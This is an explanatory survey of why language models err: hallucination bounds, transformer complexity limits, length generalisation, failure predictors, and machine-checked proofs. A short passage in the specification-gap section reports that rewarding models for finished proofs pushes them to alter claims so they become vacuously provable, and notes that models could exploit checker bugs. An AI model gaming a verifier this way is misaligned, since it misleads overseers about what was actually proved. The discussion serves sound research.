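Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, prove a bound on how often a model makes up arbitrary facts, which are facts that nobody can work out from other facts, such as birthdays or what someone had for lunch. They assume that the training data contain no errors and that the model writes without a prompt.

The bound depends on how many facts the training data are missing. The Good–Turing estimate approximates this from the facts that appear only once. If one fact is removed at random from the data and it appeared only once, the remaining data don't contain it. So if 20% of the facts in the data appear only once, about 20% of the facts in new text from the same source will be missing from the data.

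The argument also depends on calibration. A model is calibrated if the statements it generates with a given probability have the same probability, on average, in real text. Training a model to predict text tends to make it calibrated. If 20% of the facts in real text are missing from the training data, a calibrated model has to give about 20% of its probability to statements outside that data. It has no way to distinguish the true ones from the false ones, which are far more numerous, so almost all of that 20% goes to falsehoods.

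With a probability of at least 99%,

share of invented facts ≥ share seen once − miscalibration − 300 · (facts/falsehoods) − 7/√n

where n is the number of training documents, each with at most one fact. For example, with a million documents, 20% of facts seen once, a miscalibration of 1% and a million possible falsehoods for every fact, at least

0.2 − 0.01 − 0.0003 − 0.007 ≈ 18%

of the model's facts are inventions.

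The most important assumption is that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true. This is reasonable for birthdays but not for sums. The equation 58264 + 36957 = 95221 may never appear in the training data, but a model that has learned to add can still distinguish the correct answer from a wrong one such as 95211. Kalai and Vempala see no statistical reason for a model to make mistakes on facts that follow rules, or on facts that appear many times in its training data.

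### Generating and judging

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues extended the argument to errors of all kinds by comparing writing a response with judging whether a response is valid.

Let V be the set of valid responses and E the set of plausible errors. Half of the test items are valid responses, drawn with the same frequencies as in real text, and half are random errors. The language model acts as the judge, and accepts a response if it would generate it with a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of errors. If the judge is wrong on a share J of the items, then

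error rate in writing ≥ 2J − |V|/|E| − δ

where δ is a measure of miscalibration.

The proof covers the judge's two types of mistake. Each error the judge accepts adds 1/(2|E|) to J, but the model writes that error with a probability above 1/|E|, which is more than twice as much. If the valid responses the judge rejects make up 10% of real text, they add 5 percentage points to J. A calibrated model then gives about 10% of its probability to responses that the judge rejects. The valid responses among them have a total probability of at most |V|/|E|, because there are at most |V| of them and each has a probability of at most 1/|E|. The rest of the 10% goes to errors.

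For someone whose birthday isn't in the training data, a model might give each date a probability of 1/365. There are 364 wrong dates, and 1/365 is less than 1/364, so the judge rejects every date, including the right one. It is therefore wrong on half of the items. Leaving aside "I don't know" as a valid response, the bound is

2 · 0.5 − 1/364 ≈ 99.7%

The model's actual error rate is 364/365, which is also about 99.7%.

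### Guessing and abstaining

Both teams deny that hallucination is inevitable. Kalai and colleagues describe a system that answers using a calculator and a database of questions and answers, and otherwise outputs "I don't know". It never hallucinates, which is consistent with their theorem because the system isn't calibrated. Their bound applies to base models, which are trained only to predict text. Later training can reduce errors by making a model less calibrated. *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025) reports experiments in which deliberately making models less calibrated, by shifting probability towards well-learned facts, reduced hallucinations.

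Giving up calibration may not be enough to avoid wrong answers. Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, drop calibration but keep the assumption that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true. If there are at most K facts and |U| unseen statements, each unseen statement has a probability of at most K/|U| of being true. With a million facts and a trillion unseen statements, there is at least a 99% chance that at least 99.99% of the new statements a model makes are false, whatever probabilities it gives them. More training data can't solve this as long as the model keeps making new statements about arbitrary facts.

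Das and Srivastava also trained simple models, which choose each word based on the last few, on 2,350 customer reviews. The share of generated texts that were new closely tracked the share that judges didn't accept as reviews. This is weak evidence about modern models, which learn many rules that let them say new things correctly. The researchers say it is unclear whether the pattern would hold for modern models.

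If abstaining works, why do models still guess? Kalai and colleagues blame the tests that developers use to compare models. Most give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess can only help. Of ten widely used tests, only one gave any credit for expressing uncertainty. The researchers suggest subtracting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer and stating this in the question. If t is 75%, a mistake costs 3 points, and a guess that is right with probability p scores

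p − 3(1 − p) = 4p − 3

on average, which is above zero only if p is more than 75%.

*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), a newer version of the paper, tests this idea by giving 4,326 factual questions to four models from 2025. It adds a check in which the model answers twice and abstains if its answers disagree. The check lowered Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy from 71% to 61%, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. When each mistake lost one point, however, the check raised the model's average score from 0.43 to 0.52.

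Stating the penalty in the question made the models abstain more often, but not often enough. With penalties of 3 or 9 points and no check, all four scored below zero, which is worse than never answering. These models could evidently have avoided many of their mistakes, and no theorem shows that those mistakes were unavoidable.

### What one forward pass can compute

Some models are wrong because they are too simple for the task. Kalai and colleagues give the example of a trigram model, which predicts each word from the two before it. It has to complete both "She lost it and was completely out of" and "He lost it and was completely out of" with either "her mind" or "his mind". Both prompts end in the same two words, so the model gives the same probabilities for each and is wrong at least half the time on average.

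Transformers can access the whole prompt, but they have a fixed number of layers. *The Parallelism Tradeoff* (2022), by Merrill and Sabharwal, shows how this limits them by translating transformers into circuits of threshold gates, which output 1 if enough of their inputs are 1. TC⁰ is the class of problems that such circuits can solve when their depth, the length of the longest path from input to output, stays fixed as the input grows and their number of gates grows at most polynomially.

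The theorem covers transformers at logarithmic precision, where numbers have about c · log₂ n bits for a prompt of n tokens. Such a number has only about nᶜ possible values, so a circuit of polynomial size can look up the result of any operation on it. Threshold circuits of fixed depth can also add up n such numbers closely enough for attention. If that takes depth a, a transformer with d layers becomes a circuit of depth

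3 + (9 + 2a)d

which doesn't depend on n. Everything that a transformer computes in one forward pass is therefore in TC⁰. *A Logic for Expressing Log-Precision Transformers* (2022) gives a sharper version, in which every such transformer corresponds to a sentence in a logic that can express "for most positions".

TC⁰ includes adding and multiplying whole numbers of any length, so this theorem doesn't explain why models get long sums wrong. Combining a long list of rearrangements of five objects into one is a standard example of a problem that probably lies outside TC⁰. It is among the hardest problems in NC¹, a class for circuits whose depth can grow with the logarithm of the input length. Most theorists expect NC¹ to be larger than TC⁰, but they haven't proved it. Many claims about what transformers can't do depend on unproved assumptions like this one. *Circuit Complexity of Hierarchical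 Knowledge Tracing and Implications for Log-Precision Transformers* (2026), for example, leaves open whether TC⁰ contains the problem of working out which skills a student has mastered from a deep tree of prerequisites.

*On Limitations of the Transformer Architecture* (2024), by Peng and colleagues, gives an argument that doesn't need this assumption. Suppose a prompt lists 10,000 people and their mothers, then lists each mother's home town, which is one of 10,000 towns, and ends with the question "What is the home town of Ann's mother?" Answering it means composing two functions, one from person to mother and one from mother to town.

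Imagine that one player holds the list of mothers, another holds the list of towns, and a third has to answer. With a single attention layer, information moves between positions only once. The player with the towns therefore has to send a message without knowing who Ann's mother is, so the message has to describe the whole list. That takes about

10,000 · log₂ 10,000 ≈ 133,000 bits

But attention passes on only weighted sums of vectors. *Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer* (2024) gives the size of such a message as 2Hdp bits, for H heads, vectors of length d and p bits per number. With 32 heads, vectors of length 128 and 16-bit numbers, this is 131,072 bits, slightly too few to give every list of towns a different message. Some lists must therefore produce the same message, so some answers will be wrong. The shortfall grows for larger lists.

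Real models have dozens of layers, so we can conclude little about them from this result alone. *Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer* extends the argument to L layers with a task that requires composing functions one after another. To solve it, the model again needs longer vectors as the input grows.

### Writing down the steps

These limits apply to a single forward pass. With a chain of thought, each pass can use the results of earlier ones. The model can combine a list of rearrangements by writing down the running result after each one. It can find the home town of Ann's mother by writing the mother's name first and then looking up the town.

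| Task | Limit on one forward pass | With a chain of thought |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding every Presburger statement | Impossible, proved | Still impossible with polynomially many tokens |
| Combining long lists of rearrangements | Impossible if NC¹ is larger than TC⁰ | Possible, one step at a time |
| Composing two large functions | Impossible for one layer of limited size, proved | Possible, by writing down the intermediate result |

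The result that transformers are Turing-complete assumes chains of thought of any length. A transformer computes each token in polynomial time, so a chain of polynomial length can't solve problems that need more than polynomial time. *On Limitations of the Transformer Architecture* also proves that composing functions repeatedly can require a chain whose length grows at least as fast as √N, where N is the size of the problem.

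"Possible" here means that suitable weights exist, though training may not find them. Still, writing out steps does help in practice. When asked in 2025 how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK, DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in all ten trials. Kalai and colleagues report that DeepSeek-R1, which writes a chain of thought, spelled out the word and correctly counted one D.

Tools can remove other limits. A calculator handles long sums, and a database can supply a birthday that appeared only once in the training data. Xu and colleagues accept that their main theorem doesn't cover models that get information about the truth from outside. But a model with ordinary software tools is still a program, so it still can't settle every undecidable question.

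These theorems are formal analyses of correctness. They prove, from a precise description of the models and the right answers, that the error rate can't be zero for certain tasks. They are much less useful to someone deciding whether to trust a particular answer. Someone who has proved that at least 18% of the birthdays a model gives are invented still doesn't know which ones, and the composition theorem can't be used to predict which towns the model will get wrong. That would require knowing in advance which inputs make a particular model fail.

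## Can the inputs on which a model fails be predicted in advance?

A useful prediction would be a failure condition, a rule like "this model gets a sum wrong whenever a carry runs through more than six columns". To test the rule, someone has to write it down first, then draw new sums and compare the predicted failures with the model's actual mistakes.

Suppose a model gets 100 out of 1,000 new sums wrong, and a rule for predicting its mistakes flags 150 sums, including 80 of the mistakes. The rule's hit rate is 80%, and its false alarm rate is about 8%, because it also flagged 70 of the 900 correct answers. Both rates matter, because a rule that flagged every sum would catch every mistake but also flag every correct answer. The rule should also take less computation than running the model and checking the answer. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) argues that explanations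 of a model's internals should yield predictions of this sort, so that they can reveal failures that existing tests miss.

Proofs from a model's weights can guarantee that it answers some inputs correctly, but so far only for tiny models. Raju and Netrapalli's two-parameter formula fits much larger models, but it gives only an average accuracy for each length.

### From short inputs to long ones

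The most developed theory is about length generalisation, staying correct on inputs longer than any in the training data. *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) links length generalisation to C-RASP, the small counting language for which an automatic verifier already exists. C-RASP programs count positions and compare the counts. One version can also look back a fixed distance or tell odd positions from even ones. The same program must work for inputs of every length.

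A simple C-RASP program can decide whether a string has more a's than b's by counting each letter and comparing the two counts.

One task is to decide whether the last letter other than e in a string of a's, b's and e's is b. The answer is yes for "abee" and no for "bae". The letter counts don't show which letter came last, and Huang and colleagues prove that no C-RASP program can solve this task.

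C-RASP programs also cannot copy arbitrary text or add long numbers. This is because, when the input is split in half, a program can use only a set of counts from the first half, apart from a few symbols next to the split. A count up to 1,000 takes about 10 bits, so a program with 20 counts keeps about 200 bits, which is too few to copy 1,000 random bits.

The theory therefore predicts that a transformer trained on short examples will correctly compare the numbers of a's and b's in longer strings, but will make mistakes on long sums.

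### What the theory assumes about training

Huang and colleagues prove the positive half of this prediction for an idealised kind of training. For each maximum length n, training selects a transformer that is correct on every input up to length n/2 and is close to the simplest transformer that meets this condition. A simple transformer here has few layers and heads, low precision, small weights and little attention that depends on long distances. If a C-RASP program for the task exists, the selected transformer is correct on every input up to length n once n is large enough.

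The proof works by elimination. The limit on complexity leaves only finitely many algorithms, and each wrong one makes its first mistake at some input length. Once the training inputs are long enough to expose all these mistakes, only correct algorithms are left.

Real training uses a sample of inputs, adjusts the weights in small steps and has no such penalty for complexity, although Huang and colleagues think the usual way of setting the initial weights has a partly similar effect. The proof also covers only transformers that have a learned vector for each position or no position information. Many recent models instead use rotary encoding, for which the evidence is experimental.

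The theorem doesn't show how long the training inputs have to be. *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* (Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues, 2026) proves that no algorithm can compute a sufficient length from the size of the C-RASP program, even for programs with two layers. If one could, it would be possible to decide whether any two programs are equivalent by comparing them on all inputs up to that length. No algorithm can decide this, because a C-RASP program can encode an equation in whole numbers and accept an input only if the equation has a solution, and no algorithm can decide for every equation whether it has one. For a restricted version of C-RASP that matches fixed-precision transformers, a sufficient length can be computed. It grows exponentially with the size of the program, and in the worst case no shorter length is enough.

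The prediction that models will fail on longer inputs when a task is outside C-RASP is not a theorem. Yang and colleagues cite an older experiment in which models with up to 3 billion weights learned 15-digit addition but could not add 20-digit numbers. However, models trained on 30-digit addition could add 60-digit numbers, even though addition is outside C-RASP.

### How well the prediction does

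Huang and colleagues trained small transformers from scratch on inputs of up to 50 symbols and tested them on inputs of 101 to 150 symbols. The tests included 17 formal languages, which are sets of strings defined by a rule. A string counted as correct only if the model got every step right. The models succeeded on the 13 languages for which the researchers had found a C-RASP program, and failed on the four for which they had proved that none exists. However, earlier researchers had tested transformers on these 17 languages in 2020, so the theory was partly explaining known results.

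*Algebraic Decomposition Theory for Transformer Length Generalization* (Yang, Veseli and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to predicting failures. It gives an efficient algorithm for deciding whether any given regular language (one that a machine with a fixed number of states can recognise) is in C-RASP. The answer can differ even between similar languages. For example, the language of strings built from the blocks "ab" and "bbaa" is in C-RASP, but the one built from "ab" and "aabb" is not.

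They then trained models on 125 languages, many of them randomly generated, with strings of up to 50 symbols. Accuracy stayed nearly perfect up to 500 symbols on languages inside C-RASP, but usually collapsed soon after 50 on languages outside it. The published curves show the best training run for each language, with settings chosen for accuracy on the longest strings. The failures are more convincing because even the best runs failed, but an ordinary run on a language inside C-RASP could do worse than the curves show.

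*On the Ability of Transformers to Verify Plans* (2026) uses an extension called C\*-RASP, which has a similar guarantee. According to *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)* (2026), the idealised training behind these guarantees can involve a growing vocabulary as well as growing lengths.

### Remembering one bit

Researchers had noticed the problem with the last letter before this theory existed. Liu, Ash and colleagues (2023), in *Exposing Attention Glitches with Flip-Flop Language Modeling*, gave transformers a memory task with three instructions, each followed by a bit. "Write" stores the bit, "ignore" does nothing, and "read" must be followed by the last stored bit. After

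write 0, ignore 1, ignore 0, read

the right answer is 0.

The main transformer had 19 million weights and trained on sequences of 512 symbols in which about 80% of the instructions were "ignore". It seemed to learn the task perfectly, but it made occasional mistakes when 98% of the instructions were "ignore", so that the last "write" was often far away, and when only 10% were. Liu and colleagues called these mistakes attention glitches. The error rate varied a lot between training runs that differed only in their random numbers. An LSTM, a type of recurrent network, trained on a twentieth as much data and made no mistakes in any of 100 runs.

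One likely cause is that softmax spreads attention more thinly over longer inputs. Suppose the right position has a score 8 higher than all the others. Its share of the attention among T positions is

e⁸/(e⁸ + T − 1)

This is 85% for 512 positions but only 6% for 50,000. Making attention sharper doesn't fully solve the problem, because a sharp head can attend to the wrong "write".

Liu and colleagues trained 10,625 transformers to look for ways to reduce the errors. Penalising spread-out attention cut errors about tenfold, while larger models and more data of the same kind helped less. Adding the rare kinds of sequence to the training data worked best by far, and 6 of 25 runs then showed no errors.

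### Glitches in pretrained models

Large language models have seen far more varied text than these small transformers. *Born a Transformer* (Veitsman, Jobanputra and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the same limits apply to versions of Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 with 7 to 70 billion weights. One task, finding the symbol after the last occurrence of a given symbol, is equivalent to the one-bit memory task, and the models did badly at it, as C-RASP predicts. But they also did badly at finding the symbol after the first occurrence, which C-RASP can express, and they copied strings of up to 50 repeated symbols almost perfectly, which C-RASP can't express in general. The theory therefore predicted poorly which tasks prompted models would fail on short inputs.

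The prediction did better on longer texts. The researchers asked the models to copy paragraphs of about 500 tokens of meaningless Latin. They expected errors to start only at ambiguous tokens, which are followed by different tokens in different places, like "the" in "the cat saw the dog". Almost all the errors did start at such tokens, so the condition has a high hit rate. Its false alarm rate is presumably high too, since the models must have copied most ambiguous tokens correctly, and the researchers found no further pattern in the errors.

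They also fine-tuned a GPT-2 model with 1.5 billion weights on each task, using inputs of up to 100 symbols. On inputs of up to 200 symbols, it was perfect at every task expressible in C-RASP and worse at every other task. Pretraining evidently did not remove the limit, at least in this one fairly small model.

### Interference between features

C-RASP doesn't help with a question like "What is the birth year of the author of *1984*?", because the difficulty doesn't come from length. In *Adversarial Concept Search*, Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) try to predict failures on such questions from a model's internal vectors, without running the model on the full question.

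Their starting point is that models represent features, such as "French" or "capital city", as directions in the space of internal vectors. There are more features than dimensions, so the directions can't all be at right angles. Suppose two features have directions a₁ and a₂ of length 1, and the cosine of the angle between them is 0.6. If both features are present, the vector is a₁ + a₂. A later layer that measures the first feature by multiplying with a₁ gets

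a₁ · (a₁ + a₂) = 1 + 0.6 = 1.6

instead of 1. At right angles, it would get exactly 1. In theory, an ideal decoder could still separate the features as long as only a few are present at once. Lu and colleagues assume that real layers are less than ideal, so that features with similar directions cause mistakes.

They measure the interference in a combination of n directions as

max over i of (1/n) Σⱼ |cos(aᵢ, aⱼ)|, with j ≠ i

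For the birth-year question, they run "author of *1984*" and "birth year of George Orwell" separately and compare the two internal vectors. They keep only cases where the model answers both parts correctly, so any failure on the full question comes from combining the two parts.

Llama-3.2-3B got 78.4% of the combined questions wrong, so flagging questions at random would be right 78.4% of the time. Flagging them in order of interference was right 87.3% of the time, averaged over all possible cut-offs. The figures were 78.6% and 83.6% for OLMo-7B, and 60.3% and 69.9% for Qwen2.5-14B.

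This is a modest improvement. When the researchers grouped the questions by interference, the correlation between interference and group accuracy was above 0.85 in magnitude, but averaging over groups hides most of the variation that the method can't predict. For individual questions the correlation was only −0.21, so interference accounts for about 4% of the variation in whether an answer is right.

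Lu and colleagues also predicted which facts a model would fail to recall in each of ten languages, using the fact's vector from an English prompt and a set of directions typical of that language. Their predictions beat the baseline for all three models tested, including Llama-3.2-3B, in every language except Chinese for Qwen2.5-14B, possibly because that model learned many facts directly in Chinese.

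Several controls used toy transformers trained on made-up commands such as "jump twice". Interference generally still predicted errors among commands of the same length, and in 11 of 13 settings it was a better predictor than the frequency of the words in training, alone or together. The researchers also trained 75 models on identical data with different random seeds, and ranked the commands by interference in each. If the data alone determined the errors, a model's own ranking would on average come 38th out of 75 at predicting that model's errors. It came 42nd from the worst, which is better than expected by a small but statistically significant margin.

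Internal vectors cluster by topic and type of prompt, so the researchers first subtract each cluster's average. Without this step, the prediction for Llama-3.2-3B was slightly worse than random flagging. They chose which layer to use by testing on a tenth of the combined questions, so the method needs some test results before it can make predictions.

### Predicting success on one question

A more direct approach is to train a small predictor on a model's past successes and failures. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) does this for mathematics and coding problems with linear probes. Each probe computes a weighted sum, w · h + b, where h is the model's internal vector after it has processed the question but before it generates an answer. The values of w and b are fitted so that a high sum goes with a high success rate. The probes could predict success, and the signal they used differed from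 human judgements of difficulty, was specific to the model, and varied with the method used to choose tokens. Such probes can be used to send each question to the model most likely to answer it correctly.

Good results on familiar tasks may not carry over to new ones. *Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction* (2025) studied models that estimate unknown facts from a data set, one field at a time. A model's performance on some fields was often a poor guide to its performance on another field of the same data set, and its rating of its own skill at a task was comparatively unreliable. The models' individual probabilities were also poorly calibrated, but in many tasks those closer to 0 or 1 were more accurate, which helps in deciding when to abstain.

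A predictor can also score well without learning much about a particular attempt. *Hard Issue, Weak Model, or Bad Run?* (2026) illustrates this for coding agents with a made-up example. Half of the tasks are hard and half are easy, and the agent solves 10% of the hard ones and 90% of the easy ones. A predictor that flags every hard task has a hit rate of 90% and a false alarm rate of 10%, but it can't distinguish a good attempt from a bad one at the same task. It misses the failures on easy tasks, which a second attempt would usually fix. In the paper's own tests, once task difficulty and model ability were known, the record of what the agent did added almost nothing to the prediction.

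### Why predictors go out of date

| Approach | What it predicts | Information needed | Proved or fitted | Tested on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C-RASP | Whether a task carries over to longer inputs | A definition of the task | Success proved for idealised training, failure only observed | Small transformers and a GPT-2 with 1.5 billion weights |
| Ambiguous tokens | Where copying errors start | The text to copy | Suggested by theory, observed in tests | Models with 7 to 70 billion weights |
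| Interference | Which combinations fail | Internal vectors for the separate parts | Suggested by theory, with settings chosen from test results | Toy models and models with 3 to 14 billion weights |
| Linear probes | The chance of success on one question | The question's internal vector and past results | Fitted | Language models on mathematics and coding |

Retraining changes the internal vectors, so a probe trained on the old ones may no longer work. It can also remove the failures that a predictor was built to identify. For example, a rule predicting failure on the one-bit memory task when the last "write" is far away would have been reasonable for Liu and colleagues' first models, but would have produced mostly false alarms once they had added such sequences to the training data. Developers who use a predictor to choose new training data will tend to make the predictor obsolete in the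 same way.

A new prompt changes the model's internal vectors without any retraining, and can also change the method the model uses. For example, a predictor fitted to the ordinary multiplication prompt would have predicted failures that no longer happened after Raju and Netrapalli switched to their polynomial prompt. Whether a task is in C-RASP doesn't depend on the weights, so retraining can't change it, but a prompt that makes the model write out its steps changes the task.

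A predictor of mistakes becomes less useful as the model improves, even if its hit rate and false alarm rate stay the same. Suppose it catches 80% of mistakes and also flags 10% of correct answers. If the model gets half of 1,000 questions wrong, the predictor flags 450 answers, and 89% of those are mistakes. If the model gets only 2% wrong, the predictor flags 114 answers, and 16 of those are mistakes. The user would have to check all 114 to find those 16, and would still miss the other four.

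## Does checking each output make analysis of the model unnecessary?

If a program can check every answer with little computation, nobody has to predict which answers will be wrong. The program rejects any that fail, and the model tries again. The model can make the check easier by supplying a certificate, which is evidence for its answer that a small, trusted program can verify.

Suppose someone wants two smaller numbers whose product is 1,000,009. A simple search would try the 168 primes below 1,000 as divisors, one by one. If a model replies "293 and 3,413", one multiplication shows that the answer is right. For numbers with hundreds of digits, finding the factors can take a huge amount of computing, while multiplying them still takes a fraction of a second. The user only has to trust the program that multiplies, even though the model may have guessed or a rounding error may have changed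 a token.

Some true answers have no convenient certificate. Feng and Stiller's result implies that, in general, there is probably no short certificate showing that no prompt makes a model reveal a secret. Checking the answer to 58264 + 36957 takes as much work as computing it, so there is little point in asking a model.

### Proofs that a program can check

Proof assistants extend this idea to any statement that people can write in a formal language. In Lean, a small program called the kernel checks that every step of a proof follows from the definitions, the axioms and earlier steps. In *Prediction*, Kleppmann (2025) considers writing such proofs one of the best uses for language models. If a model writes an invalid step, the kernel rejects the proof and the model has to try again.

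In September 2026, OpenAI used an internal model to prove that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the motion of fluids, can break down in finite time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presents a written proof and a version in Lean. According to the company's account, quoted by Willison (2026), AI agents found the proof in about 88 hours, and GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to formalise and verify it.

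We can be sure of this theorem without proving anything about the model, but the theorem gives no guarantee about the model. OpenAI ran the model on all the open Millennium Prize problems, and a correct proof for one doesn't show how often its other attempts were wrong.

Proofs can be too long for people to read. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) describes how Claude wrote the first complete computer-checked proof that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solutions in positive whole numbers when n is greater than 2. The work took 11 days and produced 13 million lines of Lean. But the statement of the theorem fits on one line, and a reader who trusts Lean to check the proof only has to check that line and the definitions behind it.

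Five days later, Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) gave a very short but bogus proof of the same theorem. Lean can evaluate an expression with its ordinary evaluator or by running compiled code. Because of a bug, Lean could prove with one method that a piece of text was empty and with the other that it wasn't. Any statement can be proved from that contradiction, including Fermat's Last Theorem. Lean's developers merged a fix for the underlying memory problem about three hours after the report, and fixed the remaining mismatch within five days.

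A model that makes millions of attempts could find a bug like this by accident. Trail of Bits recommends following Lean's guidance for validating other people's proofs and using a command that lists the axioms a proof depends on. Users can also run a proof through several independently written kernels. According to slides from Lean (2026), the kernels sometimes disagree, which reveals bugs that would otherwise go unnoticed.

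### Proofs about 123 libraries

Models can also write proofs about software. Google's OSS-Fuzz project tests open-source libraries by running them on huge numbers of automatically generated inputs and checking for crashes. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) reports a project with the company Theorem that turned some of these tests into proofs. Claude proved security properties for the compiled code of 123 libraries.

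EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) describes proofs that each of 239 test programs exits normally on any input under 64 MB, without a crash, a memory-safety error or a failed assertion. (An assertion is a condition the programmer expects to hold at some point in the program.) The number of possible inputs has more than 150 million digits, so testing could never cover them all.

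The existing tests supplied the specifications. Claude wrote the proofs for Rocq, another proof assistant, and Rocq's kernel checked them. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian report on the project, reports that they total about 180 million lines. A program with 18,000 machine instructions needed about 600,000 lines of proof, or 33 per instruction. The project took a few weeks.

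For comparison, experts spent years on the proof for seL4, an operating system core with about 8,700 lines of code. That proof establishes more, though, because it shows that seL4 does exactly what its specification requires. Claude proved this stronger kind of property for the Linux kernel's version of zlib, a compression program, by showing that the code follows the published standard.

In the process, Claude found and fixed hundreds of bugs that the OSS-Fuzz tests had missed. One was a buffer overflow in libexpat, a library for reading XML files, in which certain inputs made the program write outside the memory set aside for them. Where Claude had to change the code, the proof covers the repaired version, not the one people had already installed. Claude found no proof for some programs, and Anthropic published their specifications so that others could try.

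The proofs are about a model of a computer that has a RISC-V processor, a fixed amount of memory and a simplified description of Linux, and that runs one thread at a time. Each program includes its own copy of the C library, the standard code that most programs rely on. OpenNET lists multithreading, dynamic linking (loading shared code when a program starts) and faulty hardware among the risks that the proofs don't cover. Most people run these libraries on x86 or ARM processors with a different, dynamically linked C library, glibc. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) quotes a passage in which Anthropic acknowledges this.

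Leip's team has started on x86 and glibc, where even simple operations are complicated. The function that compares two pieces of text has 316 instructions and 45 jumps in the glibc version for the team's processor, compared with 14 instructions and 4 branches in the simpler C library compiled for RISC-V. The team proved that if a run of a small program reaches the programmer's own code, the run ends in a specified way. The theorem does not rule out an earlier crash in glibc's start-up code. It also assumes one particular processor, an operating system that never refuses a request for memory, and no outside interference.

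Google DeepMind used a similar method in *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) to prove security properties of the messaging app Signal's reference code, as compiled for ARM processors. One property, forward secrecy, means that an attacker who steals today's keys can't read old messages. AI agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof, which rest on about 26,000 lines of specifications and rules describing the processor. People still have to trust those 26,000 lines, about 1 for every 250 lines of proof.

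### The specification gap

A program can be wrong without crashing. For example, a date converter that always returns 1 January 1970 would satisfy the property Anthropic proved for the 123 libraries. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) covers such bugs, in which software breaks unwritten rules about how it should behave. Automated tools rarely detect these bugs because they don't cause the failures the tools look for.

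Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, point out that a proof checker can't determine whether the formal model matches the real program or whether the specification matches what people want. If a language model writes the formal model, the specification and the proof, and nobody reviews the first two, both can be wrong without any warning.

In one example, Claude had to write a formal model of Etcd, a database that keeps copies of its data on several machines. Claude essentially reproduced a model from the appendix of a research paper on Raft, the general method that Etcd uses. Its answer passed every check but had little to do with Etcd's code. In the same set of tests, the formal models written by leading AI systems were nearly always syntactically valid, but scored only about 46% for agreement with the actual code.

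Tolmach and Klaus illustrate a mismatch with what people want using the deliberately false claim that if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51. The right answer is 45, since 3ˣ⁺² is 9 times 3ˣ. An AI translator turned the claim into Lean but made x a natural number, and no natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5. In logic, "if A, then B" is true whenever A is impossible, so Lean can prove the translated claim. Rewarding a model for completing proofs encourages such changes.

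In one study that Tolmach and Klaus cite, 89.5% of an AI agent's translations of graduate-level mathematics were valid Lean, but only 60.5% kept the original meaning.

Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, argues that OpenAI's Lean proof doesn't correspond to its written proof. If so, a reader can't treat the Lean version as a check on each step of the written one. The mismatch doesn't cast doubt on the theorem that Lean checked, because a theorem can have two different proofs. Hansen also proves that resolving the ambiguities in mathematical prose is, in general, harder than the halting problem. Like Rice's theorem, this result rules out a single method that works for all texts, but a mathematician can still compare one formal statement with one question.

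One remedy is to do the translation without a language model. *A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers* (Klaus, Conejero and Tolmach, 2026) uses conventional tools to translate cryptographic code from the programming language Rust into Lean. The specifications come from existing libraries, and AI systems write only the proofs. Fixing a bug in the translation tool corrects the translation of every program that the bug affected.

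People can also run the formal model and the real program on the same inputs and compare the results. Anthropic did this with an interpreter for part of the Python language. Claude had written the interpreter and proved that it follows a formal description of CPython, the standard version of Python. The interpreter and CPython agreed on 99.95% of more than 1.7 million randomly generated programs. The disagreements, about 850 programs, were all known edge cases.

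Bugs can also be in code that the proof doesn't cover. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (kirancodes.me) describes tests of a version of zlib verified in Lean. According to the results quoted on jmason.ie (2026), the tests found no memory errors in the application code in 105 million runs, and the two bugs they did find were in code the proofs didn't cover. One was a buffer overflow in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that every compiled Lean program uses.

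### How many attempts will it take?

A checker can reject a wrong answer, but the model still has to produce a right one. In *The 4/δ Bound*, Dantas, Cordeiro and colleagues (2025) try to predict how long a model will take to produce a program that passes. They divide the work into four stages. The model writes the code, gets it to compile and finds invariants (facts that stay true each time a loop in the code runs), and then an automatic solver tries to complete the proof. The researchers assume that each attempt at a stage succeeds with probability δ and that a failed stage is repeated.

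Something that succeeds with probability δ takes 1/δ attempts on average, so the expected total is

1/δ + 1/δ + 1/δ + 1/δ = 4/δ

If δ is 0.5, the average is 8 attempts, and the chance of needing more than 16 is about 1%. If the stages have different success rates and δ is the lowest, the average is at most 4/δ.

Dantas and colleagues report more than 90,000 simulated trials, which drew each waiting time from the distribution assumed in the theorem. All of them finished in about the predicted time, but they would have done so however real models behave.

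The theorem depends on δ staying the same from one attempt to the next. Suppose instead that the chance of passing a stage is 1/4 on the first attempt, 1/9 on the second, 1/16 on the third, and so on. Every attempt then has some chance of success, but the chance of failing forever is

(1 − 1/4)(1 − 1/9)(1 − 1/16) ··· = 1/2

The chance could fall like this if failed attempts stay in the model's context and lead to more mistakes, as in Sinha and colleagues' experiments. It could also rise if the checker's error messages are helpful.

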